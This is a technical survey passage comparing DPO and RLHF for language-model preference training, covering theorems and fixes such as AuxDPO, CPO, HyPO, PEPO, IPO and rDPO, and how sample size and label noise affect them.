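The general results of Gopalan and colleagues hold for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close enough to its starting point for a linear approximation to work. The calculation in this example is exact at any $\beta$, and the damage is greater at DPO's usual setting of $\beta = 0.1$. At that setting, $t$ would be 10 and the model would give the second-best response more than 99.99% of the time, for an average reward of 2, compared with almost 3 under RLHF.

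A policy with one adjustable number is much simpler than a real language model. A large network has billions of weights, and a preference dataset typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, so the network can usually fit almost any set of margins on those pairs. The theorem is more relevant to the much larger set of responses outside the dataset, and to fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the network. It also suggests that the choice of which pairs labellers compare matters, even when every label is sound.

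### AuxDPO

The fix Gopalan and colleagues propose uses the fact that many different rewards have the same RLHF solution when the policy is restricted. In the example, increasing $t$ slightly from zero moves probability from the second response to the first and leaves the third almost unchanged, so RLHF's first step depends only on the difference between the first two rewards. Adding the same number to both, and any number to the third, would not change that step.

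AuxDPO adds adjustments of this kind to the implicit reward inside the loss and fits them together with the policy. The true rewards (2, 3, 1) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 1). The policy can represent the first part, with $t$ at −0.1 when $\beta$ is 5, and the second part is a permitted adjustment. Together they match all three pairs exactly, so the result no longer depends on which pair is most common. This value of $t$ is close to RLHF's −0.11. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, a large enough $\beta$ makes the remaining error as small as desired.

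For language models, AuxDPO trains two extra numbers for each preference pair, one per response. When each number is multiplied by the gradient of its response's log-probability, the products must average to zero. A penalty in the loss enforces this within each batch.

When the whole network is trainable, each gradient has billions of entries and a batch has perhaps a hundred responses, so the gradients will very probably be linearly independent. The adjustments then cancel exactly only if they are all zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. AuxDPO's implementation uses a soft penalty and keeps the adjustments from shrinking to zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

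AuxDPO nevertheless did well in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model judged the responses of many language models. They then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,000 multiple-choice questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1%, and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO about 52%.

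AuxDPO also outperformed DPO on two smaller models, although IPO, the variant with a squared loss, beat AuxDPO in one setting. AuxDPO's lead over DPO was especially clear when only the last layer or a small add-on was trainable, as the theory would predict. The models were scored on correct answers and correct rankings, without human raters.

### Reference models that favour the worse response

A pair can have a positive margin while its dispreferred response remains far more likely than its preferred one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the dispreferred one −40, and training moves them to −55 and −45. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 1.0, but the dispreferred response is still about 22,000 times more likely.

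Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a theorem on cases like this. Let $\delta$ stand for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. From the formula for the best policy, RLHF's optimum satisfies

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair in the dataset, meaning that the RLHF-optimal policy makes the human-preferred response more likely than the rejected one. The condition fails if the reference model gives the rejected response so much more probability than the preferred one that the reward can't reverse the order.

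The proof is less convincing than the statement because its two halves make different assumptions about the labels. Yang and colleagues use Bradley-Terry labels to show that the condition is sufficient, which means labellers sometimes choose the lower-reward response. They treat each pair's label as fixed to show that the condition is necessary, so widening the margin always lowers the loss.

Under either assumption alone, the condition does not affect whether the methods agree. With Bradley-Terry labels and an unrestricted policy, DPO's optimum is the RLHF policy whatever the reference model, consistent with Shi and colleagues' result. In the example, if the true rewards differ by 1, RLHF's optimum has $\delta$ at −20 + 10 = −10, the same value DPO reached. With fixed labels, DPO pushes every margin towards infinity, so it differs from RLHF even on pairs that meet the condition. The condition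 does identify the pairs for which RLHF's own solution leaves the worse response more likely, and DPO has the same problem on these pairs.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset based on UltraFeedback, with $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model's $\delta$ had a standard deviation of about 47, while the average correction from the reward was only 0.20.

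This figure looks worse than it is for two reasons. First, the rewards are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. A correction of 0.20 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which on that scale would mean that labellers picked the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. Second, much of the spread in $\delta$ must come from length, because longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities regardless of quality.

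To fix the problem, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective that pays the policy for a higher $\delta$ on the dataset's pairs, with a strength $\gamma$. Deriving a DPO-style loss from this new objective gives constrained preference optimization (CPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[\log \sigma\bigg(\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta} - \delta_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\bigg)\bigg]$$

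The subtracted term raises the margin that the policy must reach, especially for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. The formula as written is unusable for whole responses, so any working implementation has to rescale it. For example, a log-probability of −60 means a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so the required margin would be around 3 × 10²⁵ at the chosen $\gamma$ of 0.25.

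A second version, E-CPOC, sets a hard requirement that $\delta$ be at least $\gamma$ for every pair. It subtracts $\beta\Phi$ from the DPO margin, where

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\Big(1 + e^{\tau(\gamma - \delta_{\text{ref}})}\Big)$$

and $\tau$ controls how smoothly the correction switches on. This gives sensible numbers. In the example, with $\gamma$ and $\tau$ both at 1, $\Phi$ is 21 and the subtracted amount is 2.1. At log-probabilities of −55 and −45, the pair's weight in the update is then 0.75, compared with 0.27 under DPO, so training keeps pushing. Yang and colleagues didn't test this version.

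They did test CPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against a baseline. CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

The difference was larger when they deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset. DPO's length-adjusted win rate was then 15% to 17%, and CPO's was 24% to 28%. CPO's win rate was also lower than the 34% it scored with the ordinary reference model under the same judge. A simpler fix, which treats any negative $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ as zero, scored only 24% with the ordinary reference model, so CPO's advantage seems to have another source as well.

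### Responses missing from the dataset

Training can move probability to responses outside the dataset without changing the DPO loss. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove a difference between DPO and RLHF in terms of coverage, meaning how well the available responses represent what a policy might produce.

In the example about boiling eggs, with $\beta$ at 1, the reference model gives the two ordinary answers 50% each and never produces the third response, which is nonsense. RLHF's best policy gives the three responses 73%, 27% and 0%. A policy that gives them 7.3%, 2.7% and 90% has the same ratio between the first two, and therefore the same DPO loss on every comparison. But its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, so the RLHF objective would rule it out.

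In this example, DPO had fixed only the difference between the rewards of the two ordinary answers. Song and colleagues show that the problem persists even if DPO's implicit reward is nearly right for each covered response separately. If it is too low by a small amount $\epsilon$ on both ordinary answers, their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-\epsilon/\beta}$, and the lost probability goes to the third, nonsensical response. With an error of 0.1, that response gets about 10% of the probability when $\beta$ is 1, and 63% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

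The theorem shows that such a policy fits the data, but not that training would find it. In a real network, the reference model gives every response some probability, so the KL divergence is finite, though it can still be large. If the reference model produced the nonsense one time in a million, the policy that favours it would have a divergence of about 12.

Song and colleagues also prove what each method needs to succeed. For DPO, the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ must stay below a constant $C$ for every policy training might consider. The shortfall from the best possible objective is then at most proportional to $C$ times the square root of the average squared error in the implicit reward. For RLHF, the ratio has to be bounded only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This is enough because the reward model's outputs are limited to a range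 $[-R, R]$, and optimising a bounded reward can't push the KL divergence above $2R/\beta$.

The bounds are far too loose to use as numerical estimates, so the comparison between the methods is more informative than either bound. Among the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens, some have a reference probability below 10⁻⁹⁴. If the policy could put all its probability on any one of these, $C$ would have to exceed 10⁹⁴. RLHF's restriction is also loose, since it allows a KL divergence of up to 100 when rewards are between −5 and 5 and $\beta$ is 0.1.

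Sampling from the current policy helps because any nonsense the policy has begun to produce appears in the samples, and the KL penalty then lowers its probability without anyone labeling it. Song and colleagues use this in HyPO, which combines the DPO loss on the fixed dataset with a KL penalty measured on fresh responses from the policy. HyPO has to generate text during training, but it needs no reward model or value model.

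In a test on summarizing Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO, and a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44%, as judged by GPT-4. HyPO still fell short of PPO's published results, so DPO's missing KL penalty can't be the whole reason for PPO's advantage on this task.

Coverage, as these theorems define it, ignores generalisation, which may help or harm in a neural network. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, and gave DPO comparisons among only 50 of them. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell, so displacement had a good outcome in this case. When they removed the features, so that the model could learn nothing about one response from another, the probability of unseen responses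 rose regardless of their quality. Language models have something like features, but nobody can guarantee that these generalise in the right direction.

Even with good coverage, DPO can fail when the policy is restricted. In the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, which is the best possible coverage, yet DPO still made the model worse. This is consistent with the guarantee for DPO, which assumes that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on the covered responses. A restricted policy may be unable to achieve that accuracy.

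### Guarantees against over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on its training objective while the true quality of its responses falls. With finite data, DPO and RLHF are both prone to it because they treat the estimated reward as exact. If few comparisons bear on a response, its estimated reward can be high by chance, and training will then favour that response.

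Several researchers have modified DPO to be pessimistic, meaning it discounts uncertain rewards. The aim is to guarantee that if the data cover one good policy, the trained model will be competitive with that policy, no matter how poorly the data cover the others. Two methods from 2024 achieved this, one by replacing the KL penalty with a stricter one and the other by adding an SFT term to the loss. However, their guarantees assume access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the responses, or to another model known to be close enough to it. Outside developers can't obtain these probabilities for UltraFeedback, which contains responses from GPT-4.

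*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a method called PEPO. PEPO splits the preference pairs into several equal subsets and trains a separate model on each with a slightly altered DPO loss. To save memory, the models share one network and differ only in small add-on matrices. When generating text, PEPO scores each response by the lowest probability any model gives it, after a correction that puts the models on a common scale.

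Suppose three models assign probabilities of 40%, 2% and 1% to a strange response, and 50%, 60% and 55% to a sensible one. Ignoring the correction, the minimums are 1% and 50%, so the sensible response becomes 50 times as likely as the strange one. One model's chance overestimate no longer matters unless the other models make it too.

Finding the minimum probability across the models for every possible response would be impossible, but PEPO can draw a response from one model and accept it with a probability equal to that response's minimum divided by the probability the sampling model gives it. If PEPO rejects the response, it draws again. This takes longer when the models disagree, but a token-by-token approximation is faster.

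The proof covers the tabular case, in which the model stores a separate value for every combination of prompt and response and learns nothing about one prompt from another. Language models have to handle new prompts, so the guarantee doesn't transfer to them directly. However, Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Splitting the data also means that each model learns from only a fraction of the pairs, which could hurt when there are few pairs.

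### Which method wins when the models are too weak

Restricted policies put DPO at a disadvantage, but RLHF can be limited by its reward model. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods when the policy model, the reward model, or each of them cannot represent what it should. They measure success by average true reward minus the KL penalty, the objective both methods are meant to optimise.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
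|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimal policy** | Equal, and both optimal | DPO at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good, sometimes better | Equal if both models are equally expressive; otherwise either can win |

If the policy is too weak but the reward model is not, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy that the network can express, whereas DPO may learn a different one, as in the example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the policy's latest responses, doesn't always close the gap.

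DPO has the advantage when the policy is strong and the reward model is weak. If a reward model can't distinguish a correct calculation from an incorrect one and scores them equally, RLHF will leave their relative odds unchanged, however many comparisons labellers supply. A policy large enough to recognise the difference can learn it through DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labels. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why DPO beat PPO in the original 2023 paper, whose reward model they consider relatively weak.

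When the reward model and the policy are both too weak to represent the true reward, but can express exactly the same rewards as each other, DPO and reward-based training fit the same reward and produce the same policy. Online DPO can beat both in this case, because its fresh samples change which preference pairs count most.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They treated an existing harmlessness reward model as the ground truth, weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and weakened the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. The experiment used three random seeds and a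 model far smaller than current ones, and the researchers introduced the weaknesses deliberately. It therefore confirms the mechanism more than its practical importance.

It is hard to say which case describes a large language model. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which suggests the case that favours DPO. But size alone doesn't determine which case applies, because the policy has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy must choose the first token before the rest exists, so it has to represent how good the likely continuations are.

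Suppose that after the word "It", the reference model is equally likely to complete a response with a reward of 1.5 or one with a reward of 0.5. The value that the optimal policy must attach to "It" is

$$\beta \log\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1.5/\beta} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{0.5/\beta}\right)$$

This is 1.12 when $\beta$ is 1 and 1.43 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy, which depends on the reference model and $\beta$ as well as on what people prefer. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, and they prove that learning a policy can also require more comparisons than learning a reward model.

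All of these comparisons assume that RLHF's reinforcement learning stage finds the best policy for its reward model. In practice, PPO may fall well short of that policy. A theorem in which RLHF outperforms DPO therefore describes what RLHF could achieve, and a developer with a poorly tuned PPO run may still do better with DPO.

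## What statistical theory says about few comparisons

The theorems on restricted policies and missing responses mostly assume unlimited comparisons. A developer with only a few hundred preference pairs has the further problem that another few hundred from the same labellers might produce a different model. Whether DPO is stable here depends on which kind of stability one means.

### Four kinds of stability

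A training method can be stable in at least four ways:

- The optimiser doesn't diverge, so the loss falls steadily.
- Repeated runs on the same data end in similar models.
- The results tolerate changes to settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate.
- A fresh sample of comparisons would lead to a similar model.

Rafailov and colleagues' theoretical argument for DPO's stability is that its optimiser should make less noisy updates than PPO's. This should also help repeated runs agree, since they differ in little except the order of the pairs. The argument has little bearing on how results vary with the settings, and none on how they vary with a fresh sample, because it assumes a fixed dataset.

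A method can be repeatable and still depend heavily on its sample. A computer can fit a curve with ten adjustable coefficients exactly through ten noisy measurements. It will draw the same curve every time from the same data, but ten new measurements would give a very different curve.

Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO is consistent under suitable assumptions about the data, meaning that its estimate approaches the truth as the number of comparisons grows without limit. Consistency doesn't imply that an estimate from 500 comparisons is close to the truth.

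### Why a single label looks unanimous

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains how DPO can overfit a small sample. Most preference datasets have one label per pair. If 70% of labellers would choose one response over the other, the observed preference rate from a single label is still either 100% or 0%. Three labels would all agree 37% of the time, and five labels 17% of the time.

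The log-ratio gap $h$, which is the margin divided by $\beta$, measures how far training has shifted the log-odds between the two responses. Suppose that 70% of labellers would choose $y_w$ and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The margin that predicts this is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The corresponding gap is about 8.5, which multiplies the original odds of $y_w$ by about 4,800. But the dataset has only one label for the pair, and the loss on that label is still 0.36 at this gap. Training can reduce the loss to 0.01 by widening the gap to about 46, which multiplies the original odds by about 10²⁰.

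Such a gap is more plausible than it sounds because it adds up over many tokens. If each response has 100 tokens, the gap arises when every token of the preferred response becomes 26% more likely and every token of the other becomes 21% less likely.

The extra fit makes the model worse at predicting new labellers. Before training, the expected loss on a new labeller's choice between these two responses is 0.69. It falls to 0.61 at a gap of 8.5, returns to 0.69 by a gap of 18, and reaches 1.39 at a gap of 46.

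A larger $\beta$ doesn't remove the problem. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a gap of only 9.2 gives a loss of 0.01, but the loss still has no minimum, so further training widens the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a unanimous preference implies an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs the KL penalty in the RLHF objective at any finite $\beta$. The penalty is therefore ineffective when there are too few comparisons to trust a unanimous preference.

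Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible responses and one label for each of the three pairs, which together ranked the responses consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave the top response practically all the probability at every strength of regularisation they tried. They repeated each run with ten random seeds, and the results were so similar that the confidence intervals are hard to see on their graphs, even though the policy depended entirely on three labels.

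A new set of labels could easily change which response wins. Suppose that labellers prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model means they prefer A to C 84% of the time. With one label per pair, A wins both of its comparisons in 59% of samples, and DPO then puts all the probability on A. B wins both of its comparisons in 21% of samples and C in 5%, so in about a quarter of samples DPO puts all the probability on the wrong response. In the remaining 15%, the labels form a cycle, and the best fit leaves the policy unchanged.

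The same reasoning applies to responses that never win. If 500 pairs contain 1,000 different responses, half of them lost their only comparison, and DPO can always reduce its loss by making those responses less likely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this less disruptive than a single dominant response but much more common in real data.

RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, so its rewards could in principle also grow without limit, but in practice developers regularise the reward model or stop training it early. If the reward model rates the preferred response only 1 point higher, RLHF's optimal gap at a $\beta$ of 0.1 is 10, no matter how long the reinforcement learning stage runs. DPO has no separate reward model, so the length of its single training run determines both how closely the implicit reward fits the labels and how far the policy moves. The difference between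 the methods therefore comes as much from how long developers train as from the DPO loss.

### Losses with a finite target

The remedy Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is IPO, the variant with a squared loss. They start from a general objective that rewards the policy for some increasing function of the probability that its response beats one from the dataset's source. For DPO and RLHF under the Bradley-Terry model, that function is the log-odds, which has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% then counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force even when the labels are unanimous. The loss for one pair is

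$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. With $\tau$ at 0.1 and a single label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 5. If many labellers judge the pair and split 70:30, the squared errors in the two directions balance at a gap of 2.

IPO limits the gap, but how cautious the policy is depends on the $\tau$ the developer chooses. For the three responses in a consistent order, starting from equal probabilities, the IPO loss is lowest when the top response has 96% of the probability at a $\tau$ of 0.1 and 45% at a $\tau$ of 1. Changing $\beta$ in DPO would make no difference to the final result.

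Label smoothing, which conservative DPO uses, keeps the logistic loss but mixes in the loss for the opposite label with a weight of $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 10% and $\beta$ at 0.1, the target gap for a single label is about 22. This is finite but still too large for a pair on which only 70% of labellers agree. The model would predict new labels for that pair slightly worse than before training. Smoothing of 30% would give the right gap, 8.5, but a developer with one label per pair doesn't know how much labellers disagree, and the rate of disagreement differs from pair to pair.

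Smoothing also distorts the result when labels are plentiful, because it shrinks the preferences that the data show. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct this bias with a loss called robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the opposite-label term and rescales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

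Here $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which random errors flip the labels. If errors flip 10% of labels, a true preference of 75% appears as 70%, and rDPO recovers the gap that corresponds to 75%. Averaged over the errors, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

| Loss (with $\beta$ or $\tau$ at 0.1, $\varepsilon$ at 10%) | Target gap, one label | Target gap, many labels split 70:30 |
|---|---|---|
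| DPO | no limit | 8.5 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 22 | 6.6 |
| rDPO | no limit | 11 |
| IPO | 5 | 2 |

On a pair with a single label, rDPO pushes harder than DPO. As the margin grows, DPO's push shrinks toward zero, while rDPO's levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.125 when $\varepsilon$ is 10%. The correction for wrong labels relies on errors cancelling across many similar pairs, which a small dataset may not have. A developer who uses rDPO on few pairs therefore has even more reason to limit training in some other way.

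### Early stopping and shared parameters

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can curb the overfitting. It works because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. If plain gradient descent trained on a single pair with small steps, and only the pair's weight changed the size of the gradient, reaching a gap of 46 would take about 47 times as long as reaching 8.5. Optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop rescale small gradients, so they can shorten this delay considerably. The demonstration with three responses used Adam, and its 18,000 steps on three labels are far more training than any developer would choose.

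A small learning rate has a similar effect, since it limits how far the weights can move in a given number of steps. With 500 pairs, it may limit them too much. With the default settings of Rafailov and colleagues, one pass through the data takes eight updates, and the learning rate would reach its full value only after about 19 passes. A developer who kept these defaults and made one or two passes would hardly change the model. Making more passes or raising the learning rate fixes this but brings back the risk of overfitting.

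The three-response demonstration also gives each response its own adjustable number, so training can fit every label exactly. A real language model uses the same weights for every prompt, which helps prevent this. If a dataset has 100 similar pairs whose labels split 70:30, and the model can't tell the pairs apart, it has to treat them like one pair with 100 labels, and the best gap is again 8.5.

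This protection is only partial, because a network with billions of weights can usually distinguish the pairs if trained long enough. The protection is probably strongest early in training, when changes that help many pairs at once dominate the updates. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for DPO, IPO and SLiC in this early phase. It holds only for a limited number of steps, inversely proportional to the learning rate, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value.

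The analysis uses a very simple task. Each response is a single token, and the prompts form two clusters in the network's last hidden layer. Labellers prefer one token for the first cluster and the other token for the second. All prompts share the output layer's weights. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model ranks only an exponentially small share of new pairs wrongly, even when some labels are wrong. This supports the idea that shared weights and short training can protect DPO, but choosing between two tokens is much easier than writing a paragraph.

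### How error shrinks with more comparisons

Finite-sample bounds describe the error that remains after training on $n$ comparisons. They usually also depend on $d$, the number of quantities the model must estimate. Shi and colleagues use such bounds to compare DPO with fitting a separate reward model.

In the example, responses have two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity if it is fitted to explain the labels with only a few features. Its squared error in predicting reward differences is then at most about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is about $d/n$.

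DPO can't take advantage of a reward that depends on only a few features, because the right probability for the first token also depends on the value of the likely continuations. The sum of the reward and this value may depend on all the features. If the policy instead chose a whole response in one step, with scores linear in the same features, DPO and the reward model would have the same target, and the gap in the sample size they need would disappear.

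The size of the advantage depends on how sparse real preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter for a reward model with a frozen backbone. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 345, compared with a $d$ of 1,000. Ignoring unknown constants, the reward model would need about a third as many comparisons as DPO. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the twentyfold difference between $k$ and $d$.

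The rate of $k \log d/n$ requires an estimator that directly restricts the number of features, which is generally impractical to compute for large $d$. A practical alternative has a guarantee of only $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. The proof that no estimator can beat $d/n$ for DPO also requires $n$ to be at least on the order of $d^2$, or a million comparisons in this example. With that many comparisons, the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's, so the theorem establishes an advantage for reward models only with the impractical estimator. Ordinary reward models don't search for sparse solutions. In a small experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, Shi and colleagues did find that reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank, but this may have other causes.

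Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a more general bound that doesn't require Bradley-Terry preferences. It limits the excess loss, the difference between the trained model's expected DPO loss and the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. To keep the loss finite, they clip each response's score to a range from $-B$ to $B$, which ordinary DPO doesn't do. The bound adds up four terms: one for what the network can't represent, one for preferences that no single score can represent, one for the network's complexity, and a sampling term. With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the sampling term is

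$$2\log\big(1+e^{2B}\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The sampling term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Wills and colleagues convert the excess loss into contextual preference accuracy, which measures how often the policy raises the odds of the preferred response over the other, relative to the reference model. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. Because of this second square root, halving the sampling term's effect on accuracy takes 16 times as many comparisons.

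With 500 pairs, $B$ at 1 and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.26, which allows a shortfall of 72 percentage points. Even coin flips would fall short by at most 50. Reducing the allowed shortfall to 10 points would take about 1.3 million pairs, even if the other terms were zero, which they would not be. If the network were flexible enough to fit random labels on the 500 pairs, the complexity term would be close to 8, while the clipped loss can't exceed 2.1.

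### Which pairs the labellers compare

Bounds that depend only on $n$ treat all comparisons as equally useful. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties of the data that also matter when fitting Bradley-Terry scores, as DPO does implicitly.

An estimate can have more error and still rank two responses correctly when the true difference between their scores, called the margin, is larger. If the margin is 2, an error of 1.5 in the estimated difference leaves the order unchanged, but if it is 0.2, an error of 0.5 can reverse it.

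Connectivity describes how well the comparisons link the responses to one another. If labellers compare only A with B and C with D, they can't determine whether A is better than C, however many labels they collect. For a simple ranking of items, connectivity is a standard measure of how well linked the graph of comparisons is. For a general model, it is the smallest amount by which two scoring functions can differ on the compared pairs, relative to how much they differ on the responses of interest. When connectivity is low, two functions can be close on the training pairs but differ much more on the responses of interest.

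Their theorem combines the two. With high probability, and for any threshold $t$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P\big(|\text{true score difference}| \ge t\big) \;-\; \frac{D\,C_n}{t^2\,\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the connectivity, $C_n$ combines the model's complexity with a sampling error that shrinks as $n$ grows, and $D$ is a constant. Halving the connectivity has the same effect on the penalty as doubling $C_n$, which takes about four times as many comparisons to offset when $C_n$ shrinks with the square root of $n$.

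Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 items and a known score between −1 and 1. With 128 comparisons, a small neural network's predicted preference probabilities were off by 6.9 percentage points on average. Increasing to 512 comparisons made no difference. The error fell to 5.4 points with 2,048 comparisons and 2.8 points with 131,072, so using about a thousand times as much data as in the smallest run reduced it by only 60%. The researchers also chose the learning rate using 2,048 additional comparisons, an advantage for the smaller runs that real small projects lack.

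In a related test, spacing the items' scores evenly without changing their order increased the smallest margins. This improved accuracy most when there were few comparisons. Choosing pairs to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

They also measured connectivity for four real datasets. They used 10,000 pairs from each to fit a linear scorer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested all four scorers on UltraFeedback prompts. The scorer trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, and the one trained on SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes, was right 78% of the time. Two datasets with many safety comparisons gave lower accuracy, with 74% for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and 75% for PKU-SafeRLHF. SHP had the smallest margins of the four but the highest connectivity to the test data. Higher connectivity didn't always go with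 higher accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of Anthropic's data and did slightly better.

These results concern the order of responses, not the size of the gap between them, which is what the overfitting argument is about. Clear-cut pairs make the order easy to learn, but their labels are the most likely to be unanimous, so they provide the least information about how large the gap should be. A model trained on 500 clear-cut pairs may therefore rank new responses well even though it has moved much too far from the reference model.

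### The cost of wrong labels

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's estimation error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The result assumes that the policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on $d$ fixed features, up to normalisation, that the data cover these features well, and that the developer knows the fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels that are wrong. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives a bound for ordinary DPO. Since the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, matching the error achieved with correct labels requires $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. This factor is 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, 4 at 25%, and 25 at 40%.

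Im and Li model the task differently but derive the same factor for the number of pairs ordinary DPO needs to stay accurate. In their result, this number also grows with the inverse square of how tightly the prompts cluster, so halving that concentration roughly quadruples the data needed. Their simulations with 200 to 2,000 examples match the prediction. As the error rate rises toward one half, accuracy barely drops at first if the clusters are tight and distinct, then falls almost linearly to 50%.

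The agreement makes the factor a fairly credible guide to how much different error rates reduce the value of labels. For example, a developer choosing between 500 labels with 10% errors and 1,000 labels with 25% errors should prefer the smaller set, because the larger one is worth only about 390 labels with 10% errors. This applies only to random errors. If labellers share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, more labels reinforce it.

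### What a developer with 500 pairs can use

A developer cannot use any of these bounds to determine whether 500 pairs are enough. Most contain unknown constants that affect the answer. For instance, Im and Li's guarantee holds for a share of wrong labels up to one half minus a constant times a term that equals 0.33 for 500 pairs and a moderate concentration of 1. The guarantee would allow 17% wrong labels if the constant were 1, but none if it were 1.5.

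The meaning of $d$ is also unclear for a language model. If $d$ were 4,096, the width of the last hidden layer in Im and Li's Llama example, $\sqrt{d/n}$ would be 2.9 with 500 pairs, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 400,000 pairs. If $d$ were the total number of weights, the bound would rule out learning anything from realistic datasets. Developers get useful results from such datasets, so pretraining must make the effective number of unknowns much smaller than the number of weights. No theorem here shows how small that number is for a given model and task.

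A developer can learn more by holding out 100 of the 500 pairs for testing. The model's accuracy on them will estimate its true accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, with no assumptions about $d$ or Bradley-Terry scores. The loss on the same pairs shows when the gaps are becoming too large. To check stability under a fresh sample, the developer can train on several random halves of the remaining data and compare the models' responses to the same prompts. If the responses differ a lot, the 500 pairs don't determine the model's behaviour, even if each training run went smoothly.

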